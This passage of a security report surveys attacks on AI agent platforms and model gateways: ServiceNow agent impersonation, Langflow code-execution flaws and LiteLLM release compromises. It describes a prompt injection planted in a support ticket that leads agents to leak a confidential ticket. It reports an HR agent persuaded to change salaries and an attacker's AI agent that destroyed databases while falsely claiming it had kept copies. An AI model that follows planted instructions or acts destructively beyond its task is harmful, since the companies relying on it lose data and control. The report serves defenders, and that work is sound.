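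Calderone argues more narrowly that the checks in front of the process adapter were the only obstacle between an outsider and the server. Paperclip's developers have since barred the process adapter from imports that Paperclip classes as safe for agents, and newly imported agents now go through a company's approval process if the company requires one. Approval helps only if Paperclip correctly identifies the approver. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Server package* (2026) lists a flaw that let a user with access to a company's approvals record a decision under someone else's name, such as the chief executive's.

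## ServiceNow: outsiders who could run a company's agents

ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to run IT support, HR and customer service. It hosts many customers' instances itself, so those customers depend on ServiceNow to fix the software. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and run the company's AI agents. AppOmni, which sells security products for hosted business software, published details of the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher.

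### A chatbot that could start agents

The weakness began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Virtual Agent works out what a user wants and follows a fixed script, for example to reset a password or file a support ticket. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so employees can get help without logging in to ServiceNow. Each connection has to verify that a message comes from an approved program and identify the employee who wrote it. AppOmni explains that a shared secret can verify the program, and a feature called auto-linking can identify the employee by matching the sender to a ServiceNow account.

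ServiceNow later added AI agents, under the name Now Assist, and new connections that let outside agents give them work. Both checks on these connections were weak. ServiceNow had shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where the connections were active. Auto-linking then required only an email address, with no further proof of identity such as a code from the employee's phone, so an outsider could bypass the company's normal login.

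AppOmni itself described impersonation alone as a fairly small risk. An outsider could have written to the support staff in an administrator's name and asked for a new account, but the staff's replies would have gone to an address the outsider didn't control. The danger came from an internal function that let the chatbot start AI agents. Costello found that any active agent would run if the user had permission to start it, although customers generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only where someone had deliberately made it available.

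ServiceNow does check that permission. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, access lists determine who may start each agent but don't restrict what the agent does afterwards. ServiceNow checks the lists against the person in the conversation. Here it treated the outsider as the employee whose address they had typed in, so the check could work as designed and still let the outsider through.

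### Two permissions that set the damage

By default, an agent has the roles of the user who starts it, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "administrator". The agent also needs a tool for each action. If $P(u)$ is the set of permissions of the impersonated user $u$, and $T(a)$ is the set of actions that the tools of agent $a$ can perform, then an outsider who runs that agent can do at most

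$$P(u) \cap T(a)$$

An action has to be in both sets. Some made-up cases show how much difference each set makes:

| Impersonated user | Agent that looks up leave balances | Agent that writes support tickets | Agent that creates any record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Reads that employee's balance | Files tickets as that employee | Creates the few kinds of record that the employee may create |
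| Administrator | Reads anyone's balance | Changes anyone's tickets | Creates accounts and makes them administrators |

The outsider controls the whole instance only in the last cell. But the outsider can choose the most useful agent that the impersonated user may start, so one overly powerful agent is enough to put a company in that cell.

An owner can also run an agent under an "AI user", ServiceNow's term for a dedicated account with its own roles. The agent may then have more permissions than the person who starts it. That is sometimes necessary, but it makes the agent a potential confused deputy. An outsider could then gain as much by impersonating a junior employee as by impersonating an administrator.

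### How one agent created an administrator

Costello's demonstration used Record Management, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer that installed its AI agent software. The agent had a tool that could create a record in any table of the database. ServiceNow keeps user accounts in one table and role assignments in another, so an agent that can write to both can create an administrator account.

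On a test instance, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. Costello then set a password through the ordinary reset process and logged in. Through the agent, an outsider had only the administrator permissions that the agent's tools could use, but the new account had all of them, so the formula no longer limited what an intruder could do. The account would also have kept working after ServiceNow closed the original gap.

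The agent's tool ran in supervised mode, in which the agent asks the user for confirmation before each action. But here the impersonator was acting as the user, and could send an approval without seeing the request, which went elsewhere with the agent's other replies. Supervised mode protects against an agent that misunderstands its user or follows instructions in somebody else's text, but not against an intruder who can approve the agent's actions.

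Requiring employees to use the company's single sign-on would not reliably have stopped the attack either. AppOmni points out that an agent this powerful could have changed the login settings or created a way to reach the data without logging in.

The impersonator could have done much less with a narrower agent. AppOmni's earlier post on Now Assist, from November 2025, describes Record Management as able to write only to tables of tasks, such as support tickets. The January demonstration supports the broader description, since accounts and role assignments are not tasks. If the agent had been limited to task tables, the impersonator could still have read confidential tickets or filed false ones, but would probably have had to persuade a member of staff to create an administrator account.

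ServiceNow had found the same problem in an internal security test in 2025. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that company staff persuaded an agent for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to use the function that wrote to the pay database, but nothing prevented it. Cross calls this a gap in permissions and "not a model failure", but the model also seems to have failed, since it was persuaded to do something outside its job. Still, removing the function is more dependable than training a model never to be persuaded.

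ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* also describes a setting that limits which of a user's roles an agent gets. The agent's owner makes a list of approved roles, and the agent gets only the user's roles that are on it. For example, if the list for a leave-request agent omits the administrator role, the agent does not get administrator powers when an administrator starts it. Masking does not apply to an agent that runs under its own AI user, whose roles the owner must limit directly. It would also have done little to restrict Record Management if the approved list had included the administrator role.

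### One agent that enlists another

Costello's finding of November 2025 did not involve a false identity. It concerned agent discovery, a feature through which a Now Assist agent that cannot finish a task gets help from another agent. AppOmni lists three conditions for it, all of which the default settings met:

- The chosen AI model supports discovery.
- The agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when an owner makes them available in the same place, such as one chat window.
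- The agents are "discoverable", as they are by default once an owner publishes them.

Under these defaults, the set $D(a)$ of agents to which agent $a$ can delegate work includes every discoverable agent in the same chat window. Publishing one powerful agent there therefore extends what all the others can do.

Costello tested this with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked an agent whose job was to read and categorise tickets to process this one. That agent could not carry out the instructions itself, so it enlisted Record Management, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

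AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. It worked because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the person who had written the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email. The outcome again depended on the user and the tools, except that the relevant tools now belonged to the whole team:

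$$P(u) \cap \bigcup_{b \in \{a\} \cup D(a)} T(b)$$

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed this. Costello did not dispute the point, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The two sides disagree about who should bear the risk of a default setting. ServiceNow's position is reasonable because agents that cannot cooperate are much less useful, and customers can separate them. But according to AppOmni, users often do not realise that their agents are in a team, so they have little reason to look for the documentation.

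The defaults were also not enough on their own for these attacks, which AppOmni says succeed only if the agents' tools can act without confirmation. Supervised mode was useless against BodySnatcher, but it hinders these attacks because it asks the genuine administrator for confirmation. The administrator must still notice that an agent asked to categorise a ticket now wants to edit a different one.

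### The repair and the delay in publishing it

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026), and provided the update to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. Those customers need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

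ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent. AppOmni considers these fixes for only one instance of the problem, because customers can still build an equally powerful agent or a connection that accepts an email address as proof of identity.

Customers received an email on the day of the repair, but the public heard nothing for more than ten weeks. ServiceNow kept its short advisory behind a customer login, according to The Stack, and told Costello that the delay gave customers with their own servers time to update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) shows that ServiceNow had reserved the CVE number by 28 October and published the entry on 12 January 2026.

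BodySnatcher's score in that entry is 9.3, slightly below the worst flaws in Ruflo and Paperclip. ServiceNow chose the most severe rating for every base metric, which alone would give 10.0, but the score dropped because it also recorded that only a proof of concept existed. The entry classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent better than it describes the identity check. AppOmni puts more weight on identity and says a second proof of identity would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

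There is no public evidence that anyone used BodySnatcher against a real company. ServiceNow said it had found none, and CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 January. ServiceNow's statement is somewhat more reassuring than the same statement about Ruflo, because ServiceNow runs many of the affected instances and can examine their records. It could still have missed an attack, since an impersonator's actions might look like an employee's. The Hacker News and ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* reported attacks on ServiceNow in mid-2026, but these involved other flaws.

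### What customers can control

Costello told The Stack that customers' hands are "quite tied" when a hosted platform has such a flaw. ServiceNow's customers could not have replaced the shared secret in its code, for instance, or known about the internal function that started agents. They have more control over what an impersonator would find, because they decide which agents exist and what those agents can do.

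AppOmni advises customers to require a second proof of identity wherever a connection links outside users to accounts. The script that links the accounts must also carry out this check, so changing the setting alone is not enough. For agent discovery, AppOmni recommends small teams in which every agent serves the same task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that edits records. It also recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, and Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, gives similar advice for sensitive actions. Customers can follow the advice on teams and supervised mode without buying anything from AppOmni, but the company also recommends continuous monitoring, for which it sells a product called AgentGuard. It launched AgentGuard in November 2025, the same month it published the discovery finding.

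Unused agents are also a risk, because BodySnatcher worked with any active agent, including one that nobody had made available to employees. An example agent left over from installation could be as dangerous as one in daily use. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for overseeing agents, can require approval for new agents and flags any unused for more than 90 days. An administrator still has to review the flagged agents and switch them off. Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow now includes the tool in every package.

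## Langflow: a workflow builder attacked for its credentials

Attackers have been breaking into Langflow servers since at least spring 2025. Langflow is an open-source program, now made by IBM, for building agents and workflows by connecting components on a canvas. The first reported intruders installed cryptocurrency miners. By 2026, intruders were searching the servers for keys.

### Why Langflow runs its users' code

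Each component on the canvas contains Python code, which the server runs when someone starts the workflow. Langflow lets users supply their own code because they may need a component that nobody has written yet, such as one for an unusual database. Langflow openly offers this as a feature, whereas in Paperclip the ability to run commands came with agent settings that looked like data.

As Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, reports, the security company Horizon3.ai pointed out that all regular Langflow users can run code on the server by design. In the notation used for Paperclip, every user $u$ already has the permission $e$, so

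$$P_0 \subseteq R(u)$$

An ordinary account therefore gives its holder roughly the same access as the platform itself, including to the keys it stores. The login is the main protection for those keys, and both of Langflow's best-known flaws let attackers bypass it.

### A code checker open to everyone

Horizon3.ai found the first of these, CVE-2025-3248, in the part of Langflow that checks users' code. Anyone who could connect to the server could make it run their code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* dates the public record to 7 April 2025 and lists 1.3.0 as the first version without the flaw.

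Version 1.3.0 required a login to use the checker. Logged-in users could still run code, because that is part of what Langflow is for. The protection also depends on users having to prove who they are, but BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* reports that Langflow's default settings still included automatic login in March 2026, and advises owners to turn it off.

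On 5 May 2025, four weeks after the public record of the flaw appeared, CISA added it to the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, its list of flaws that attackers have used, with a deadline of 26 May for fixing it. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told SC Media, in *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells, which let an intruder control a server remotely. Neither CISA nor Abbasi named victims, so the scale of these attacks is unknown.

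### Twenty hours from disclosure to attack

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, affected public workflows, which Langflow lets people run without an account. The server also let visitors replace the workflow's definition with one containing their own Python code, which it ran without a sandbox. Requiring a login, the fix used in 2025, would have defeated the purpose of a public workflow. Langflow had failed to check where the code came from, according to the project's advisory, quoted in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026).

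The project published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, the security company Sysdig put vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had yet published a working exploit, but the advisory contained enough detail for attackers to write their own. The first attackers only confirmed that they could run code. By 20:55, another attacker was copying environment variables, and then searched for databases and files of secrets.

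Because these were decoys, they show how quickly attackers moved but not what any company lost. On 25 March, CISA listed the flaw as exploited. GCVE classes that listing as evidence of successful exploitation, with 80 per cent confidence.

Sysdig treats the 20 hours as part of a wider trend. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon attackers use newly published flaws. By the project's count, the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. The real fall is probably smaller, because a 2024 flaw that attackers first use four years later can't be in the figures yet, while a 2018 flaw with the same delay is. Still, Sysdig says companies take a median of about 20 days to install a fix, which was far too slow for this flaw.

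Another Langflow flaw took much longer to attract attackers. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that exposes the secret Langflow uses to sign login tokens, so a thief can pose as any user. The advisory appeared on 20 March 2026, three days after the one for the public-workflow flaw. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, saw the first attempt on 19 August, five weeks after someone added the flaw to a free scanning tool. CrowdSec had no detection rule for the flaw until 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts, but the delay suggests that attackers may wait for a convenient tool when a flaw doesn't give them immediate control.

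### KeyHunter and the keys in the environment

On 5 May 2026, Sysdig recorded a much longer intrusion through the public-workflow flaw. Clark (2026), in *NATS-as-C2*, gives the times in UTC:

| Time | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 04:13 | Began probing other AI servers, later including a model gateway |
| 09:09 | First contacted the Langflow server |
| 09:12 | Copied its environment variables, including a key pair for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud |
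| 09:21 | Used the AWS keys for the first time |
| Until 13:39 | Explored the AWS account and tried to run AI models there |
| 14:03 | Returned to Langflow to install the KeyHunter toolkit |

The intruder took only nine minutes to start using the stolen keys. The first request to AWS was for the identity of the keys' owner, which AWS returns for any valid key. Later requests concerned storage, servers, logs, spending and the account's permissions. In effect, the intruder was testing what the keys could access, which depended on the permissions the owner had set in AWS, not in Langflow. That access could have ranged from reading one storage folder, which would have been of little use, to administrator control of the whole cloud account. Clark does not report how many of the later requests succeeded.

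KeyHunter is a program for finding and testing credentials in bulk. Each copy, called a worker, searches web pages and sites where developers share code snippets, then tests any AWS keys and model keys it finds with the companies that issued them, so the operator knows which keys still work before trying to profit from them. KeyHunter did not take the keys from this server, because the intruder had them about five hours before trying to install it. The keys Clark specifically reports from the server's environment were for AWS, but the toolkit also recognises keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Langflow servers often hold as environment variables too.

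During installation, one version of the worker crashed, and the other got an error because it lacked permission to send a status message. The operator's message server, which passed orders to the workers, gave them very few permissions. A worker could report results but could not read the operator's orders or other workers' messages. Clark calls this least privilege applied to a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. An investigator who captures one worker therefore learns little about the rest.

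The Langflow server and the AWS keys in this intrusion were probably bait rather than a real victim's. Clark names no victim, and Sysdig could observe both the commands on the server and the later use of the keys.

### JadePuffer: an AI agent that destroyed a database

JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for an attacker who used an AI agent to carry out a ransomware attack, in which the attacker makes data unusable and demands payment for its return. The agent broke into a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, a vulnerability for which a fix had been available for more than a year. The first report on the attack, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July 2026, calls it the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. The agent belonged to the attacker, and Clark does not describe any use of agents on the Langflow server.

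On the Langflow server, the agent searched the environment for model keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's database, which contained stored credentials, keys and user records. It then explored the internal network and found a MinIO file store that still accepted its default password. A file there contained another pair of access keys. The agent also left a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's machine every half hour.

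Its main target was a separate production server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database as root, the account with full permissions. It also attacked Nacos directly, using an old flaw and a default signing key that had been public since 2020.

The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note. It had generated the encryption key at random and displayed it once, but did not store it or send it anywhere. According to Clark, the victim therefore could not recover the records even by paying. The agent then deleted entire databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

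Such comments are part of the evidence that the attacker was an AI. The code was full of explanations of why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. After one failed login, the agent found the fault and sent a correct 15-line repair within 31 seconds. It also responded to text planted for it to read. Together, these details are good evidence that a model wrote the code and adapted it during the attack. It is less clear how much a person had prepared, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. A person may have given it the target and the root password at the start.

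### How much of the damage came through Langflow

The origin of that password determines how much blame Langflow deserves. Let $R_{\text{before}}$ be everything the attacker could already do before breaking in. The break-in then adds at most

$$R_{\text{platform}} \setminus R_{\text{before}}$$

which is the platform's reach minus whatever the attacker could do anyway. For this purpose, the platform's reach includes the internal machines to which it can connect.

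| What the agent obtained or damaged | What let it in | Did the Langflow break-in add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the environment | Code running as Langflow | Yes |
| Credentials and user records in Langflow's database | Code running as Langflow | Yes |
| Files in MinIO, including more keys | A connection from the Langflow server, plus MinIO's factory password | Yes, though a new password would have prevented it |
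| 1,342 configuration records and whole databases on the production server | A root password, on a server open to the internet | No evidence that it did |

Clark did not see the agent find the root password on the Langflow server and says the password's origin is unknown. The production database accepted connections from the internet, so anyone with the password could have destroyed it without touching Langflow. The attacker may have already had the password and used Langflow only as a convenient machine to work from, but if the password came from another connected system, the records were within Langflow's reach.

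The first possibility is more likely, because the Langflow server also seems to have been a decoy. Clark mentions the planted text and a "jail" in which Sysdig captured a stolen file, but does not call the server a decoy. The production server appears to have belonged to a real victim, and nothing suggests that its owner also owned the Langflow server.

JadePuffer soon returned to the same Langflow server, and this second visit shows more clearly how damage depends on the platform's permissions. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the agent found that Langflow's container had access to Docker's control connection. A program with that access can start a new container that has full control of the underlying machine, so Langflow's container was no longer the barrier it had been in Ruflo's case. Langflow doesn't need this access, so an owner could have withheld it.

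The agent found a way onto the host in under five and a half minutes. It tried to run a new ransomware program aimed at about 180 file types, many used for AI models and training data. Its first attempt to download the program failed, and Clark does not report that the agent destroyed any files on this visit. Clark estimates that replacing one production model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. Backups would reduce that loss, but only if Langflow lacked permission to delete them too.

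### Why old versions stayed online

If JadePuffer's entry point was a decoy, Sysdig left it unpatched on purpose, so the attack is poor evidence that real owners neglected their updates. It does show that someone still thought a flaw from April 2025 was worth trying. Posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) report attempts as late as November 2026, on a decoy and again in search of model keys. Trying an old flaw takes very little effort, especially for an AI agent, so attackers can profit even if few vulnerable servers remain. Clark writes that many Langflow servers are still open to the internet but does not say how many run old versions.

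Operators may delay updates for several reasons. CrowdSec observes that developers usually run Langflow without a security team, and that a server often starts as an internal prototype and later ends up on the public internet. Sysdig similarly notes that data science teams may not update their tools as regularly as a company updates its main systems. Nobody may feel responsible for updating a prototype that still works. Unlike ServiceNow, Langflow's makers cannot update the copies that people run on their own servers.

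CISA's deadlines do little about this, because they bind only US federal agencies. When CVE-2026-33017 was disclosed, the fix was available only in a development build, according to BeyondMachines. CrowdSec dates the finished version, 1.9.0, to 14 April 2026, four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline of 8 April. Until then, even diligent owners had to install an unfinished version, block access to the vulnerable function or switch Langflow off.

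Owners who updated soon had to update again. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another exploited flaw in August, which affects versions up to 1.10.0. In September and October, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attacks on two more. On 28 October, IBM disclosed two flaws with severity scores of 9.8 that attackers can exploit without an account. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) lists 1.13.0 as the only safe version.

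| Flaw | Version an owner needs |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 1.7.1 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Later than 1.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | 1.13.0 |

Someone who installed 1.3.0 promptly in 2025 and never updated it would be vulnerable to every later flaw in the table. IBM's bulletin also included a flaw that let a user with few permissions get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit a component containing system commands. Such flaws are likely to recur in a program that has to accept and run new code.

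Sysdig therefore recommends keeping Langflow behind a firewall, or behind a separate server that requires its own login. This also protects against undiscovered flaws and doesn't depend on the owner installing each update within hours. It is harder for owners who publish workflows for people outside the company, since those people must be able to connect to at least part of the server.

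## LiteLLM: model gateways and the use of stolen model keys

A Langflow server usually holds the keys for one team's workflows, but a model gateway may hold the keys for every AI application in a company. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway. In 2026 attackers broke into live LiteLLM gateways and twice put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's official releases.

### Why companies put one server in front of every model

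Without a gateway, every agent needs a provider's key. If forty agents share one key, an attacker can steal it from any of them, and cancelling it stops all forty.

With LiteLLM, each agent holds a virtual key instead of a provider key. The virtual key works only at the gateway and has its own monthly budget and list of permitted models, as DevToCash's *Run a LiteLLM Proxy on Kubernetes as the LLM Gateway* (2026) explains. The gateway checks the virtual key, forwards the request with the real provider key and records the cost. An agent stuck in a loop gets an error when its budget runs out. An administrator can cut off one agent without affecting the others, or move an agent to another model without changing the agent.

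This applies least privilege well to the agents, but the gateway now has to hold everything the agents no longer hold. According to Microsoft (2026), that includes provider keys, LiteLLM's own master key, the records of virtual keys and the login details for the gateway's database. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, adds that a gateway may have permissions in the cloud account of the company using it and connections to internal tools through MCP.

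### Two altered releases in seven months

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched a machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The code in 1.82.7 ran when the gateway started. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that runs whenever any Python program starts, so the code could run even when the gateway was not in use.

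LiteLLM's makers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran while building their software. Attackers had already taken over Trivy. According to the security company Forcepoint, the altered scanner copied a publishing token from the build machine's memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The attackers then used the token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM, bypassing its usual release process. The scanner needed to read code, but it ran where it could also read the publishing token.

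Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload at 10:39. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their version, and that later cutoff is the safer one to use.

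Anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during that window without specifying an older version was at risk. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools can install it automatically as a dependency. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components. The theft therefore probably hit developers' computers and build servers harder than large company gateways. LiteLLM's makers did not say how many victims there were.

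The second altered release, version 1.107.0 on 21 October, did reach the official container images. It also started with an agent orchestration platform. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's own account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
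2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token came from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope.
3. With the owner's permissions over every repository, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers and access to other internal systems, where the search was mainly for model keys.
4. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, then used one stolen token to request the release and another to approve it.

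A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so it could publish more often. Wang points out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. That makes the token the more serious mistake. The agents needed permission to propose changes for other people to review, but because of one convenient token, $P_0$ for an experimental platform included control of everything the company published.

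*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this version also stole provider keys from the gateway's database. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the infected container images stayed up until 14:20. A company that was safe in March because it used the official image could therefore have lost every provider key in October if it updated while the infected images were up.

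### Attacks on running gateways

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan did not measure how many had been attacked. The Wiz researchers also found a flaw that let outsiders open a session with a gateway's MCP tools by presenting an invalid token, and another that let logged-in users run code as the server's administrator.

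Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days to observe attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow and several other AI programs. Wiz gives no totals, so the study is more useful for learning what attackers did than how often they did it.

Some attackers installed a cryptocurrency miner on the LiteLLM decoys by exploiting a function for testing new tool connections. The function ran whatever command the connection's settings contained, the same mistake Paperclip made with its agents. Others took the master key from the running program's memory, which requires some knowledge of how LiteLLM works. Attackers also asked the model behind a gateway to identify itself, presumably to find out what the access was worth. On other decoys, they tried prompt injection without being able to see the agent's reply, so they relied on a signal to their own server to learn whether it had worked.

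Microsoft's report of August 2026 covers three intrusions on what appear to be real organisations' systems, though it names none of them.

| System | What the intruders did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A LiteLLM gateway | Copied keys from environment variables, then provider and virtual keys from the database, and prepared the server for mining | The gateway's environment included the database login |
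| RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents | Changed the program so that it copied each new model key as someone entered it | Code running as RAGFlow could alter RAGFlow's own files |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | Searched other containers' settings for secrets and installed a miner | Kestra's container had access to Docker's control connection |

In the RAGFlow case, replacing stolen keys before the owner removed the alteration would have exposed the new keys too, because any key entered there went to the intruders. In the Kestra case, the workflow program had the same, or nearly the same, unnecessary access to Docker that JadePuffer later found on a Langflow server. Microsoft is confident that the intruders reached the LiteLLM gateway through the internet, probably by using two known flaws that together removed the need for a login. It could not determine which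 flaw gave them control of RAGFlow.

Darktrace, another security company, investigated a smaller case in which a customer ran LiteLLM on a server rented from Amazon. The server had permission to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It began mining cryptocurrency on 12 June 2026 and was offline soon after Darktrace warned the customer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). The server accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet and had received many, but Darktrace could not show that any had succeeded. It also found no evidence that the intruder had used a flaw in LiteLLM.

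The next day, someone using a different account belonging to the same customer tried and failed to list and run Bedrock models, then tried to create a new user. This looks like a search for free model access, but Darktrace had no evidence that the two events were connected.

Sean Malone, BeyondTrust's security chief, told SiliconANGLE that the intrusion followed a pattern known since at least 2018 and mattered only because of the gateway's "blast radius". That seems right, though the intruder did much less damage than the access allowed. The intruder controlled a server that could run expensive models but apparently used it for its processor.

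### What stolen model access is worth

In May 2024, Sysdig's *LLMjacking* described a more profitable use of stolen cloud credentials. Thieves had used them to try to access ten hosted model services, and Sysdig suggested that they meant to sell the access while the victim paid. LLMjacking has since become the common name for running AI models on someone else's account.

The usually quoted cost figures are old. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* reports that heavy use can cost more than $46,000 a day for Claude 2.x, released in 2023, and more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. Neither figure is a particular victim's bill. According to the same page, thieves resell access as cheap chatbot subscriptions on Telegram and Discord, and one operation, Bizarre Bazaar, is linked to more than 35,000 attack sessions.

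Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara set up poorly protected decoy services that passed requests on to AI models. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders ran up two billion billed tokens on them. A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which providers charge. Two billion tokens would cost $2,000 at an average price of $1 per million, or $20,000 at $10 per million. Outsiders used another 100 million tokens through a single OpenAI key that the researchers leaked on purpose.

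Some thieves specifically look for model access. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes an attacker who stole temporary AWS credentials that set off an alert when anyone used them. On 29 August, the machine used to steal them sent nineteen requests to models on Bedrock. The attacker's list of target files also included the settings of AI programs such as Claude Desktop, and credential files for OpenAI and Anthropic.

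In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers were also using stolen model access for further theft. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, writes that from 3 October to 5 November some of the company's decoys imitated services for running AI models. Attackers' agents began using the decoys as their own model. An agent includes its instructions and its results so far in each request to the model, so Amazon received both.

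The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that companies can use to test their own security. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), they searched the internet for LiteLLM, One API, Dify and similar programs, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool. They used ordinary methods, looking for default passwords, management pages without a login and unfinished installations, and they also exploited the Langflow flaw from April 2025. KeyHunter collects and tests keys in much the same way, but these agents also used the stolen keys to access the models that ran the search. *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"; Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its title from this loop.

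The loop matters because it changes which targets are worth an attacker's time. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $v$ on average when it does, and costs $c$ in model use. It pays when

$$pv > c$$

If someone else pays for the attacker's model use, $c$ is close to zero, so even a hobbyist's gateway with twenty dollars of credit is worth attacking.

The number of victims is less clear. Amazon's records describe work against "hundreds of targets", not all of which were necessarily victims. The agents graded their finds as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a key that worked, and level 3 for a measurable gain, such as a balance they could spend. But these grades come from the agents' own notes, and the agents could have been wrong about what they had achieved. They also treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as worth little, probably because owners cancel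 them or other thieves use them up.

### How caps and permissions change the loss

Spending limits do more about this loss than most security measures. If a thief can spend at a rate of $r$ dollars a day, the owner cancels the key after $t$ days and the provider stops serving it once it has cost $c_{\max}$ dollars, then

$$\text{loss} \le \min(r t,\; c_{\max})$$

At the old estimate of $100,000 a day, a key theft that nobody notices over a two-day weekend costs $200,000. A monthly cap of $500 limits that loss to $500 for the month. The cap limits only the model bill and doesn't protect any files or databases that the same credential opens.

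The gateway enforces a virtual key's budget, so a thief who has the provider's key can bypass that budget by sending requests straight to the provider. If a company limits every agent's spending at the gateway but sets no limit with the provider, someone who breaks into the gateway can still run up an unlimited bill.

| What the thief has | What it allows | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's virtual key | The models on that key's list, through the gateway | The key's own budget |
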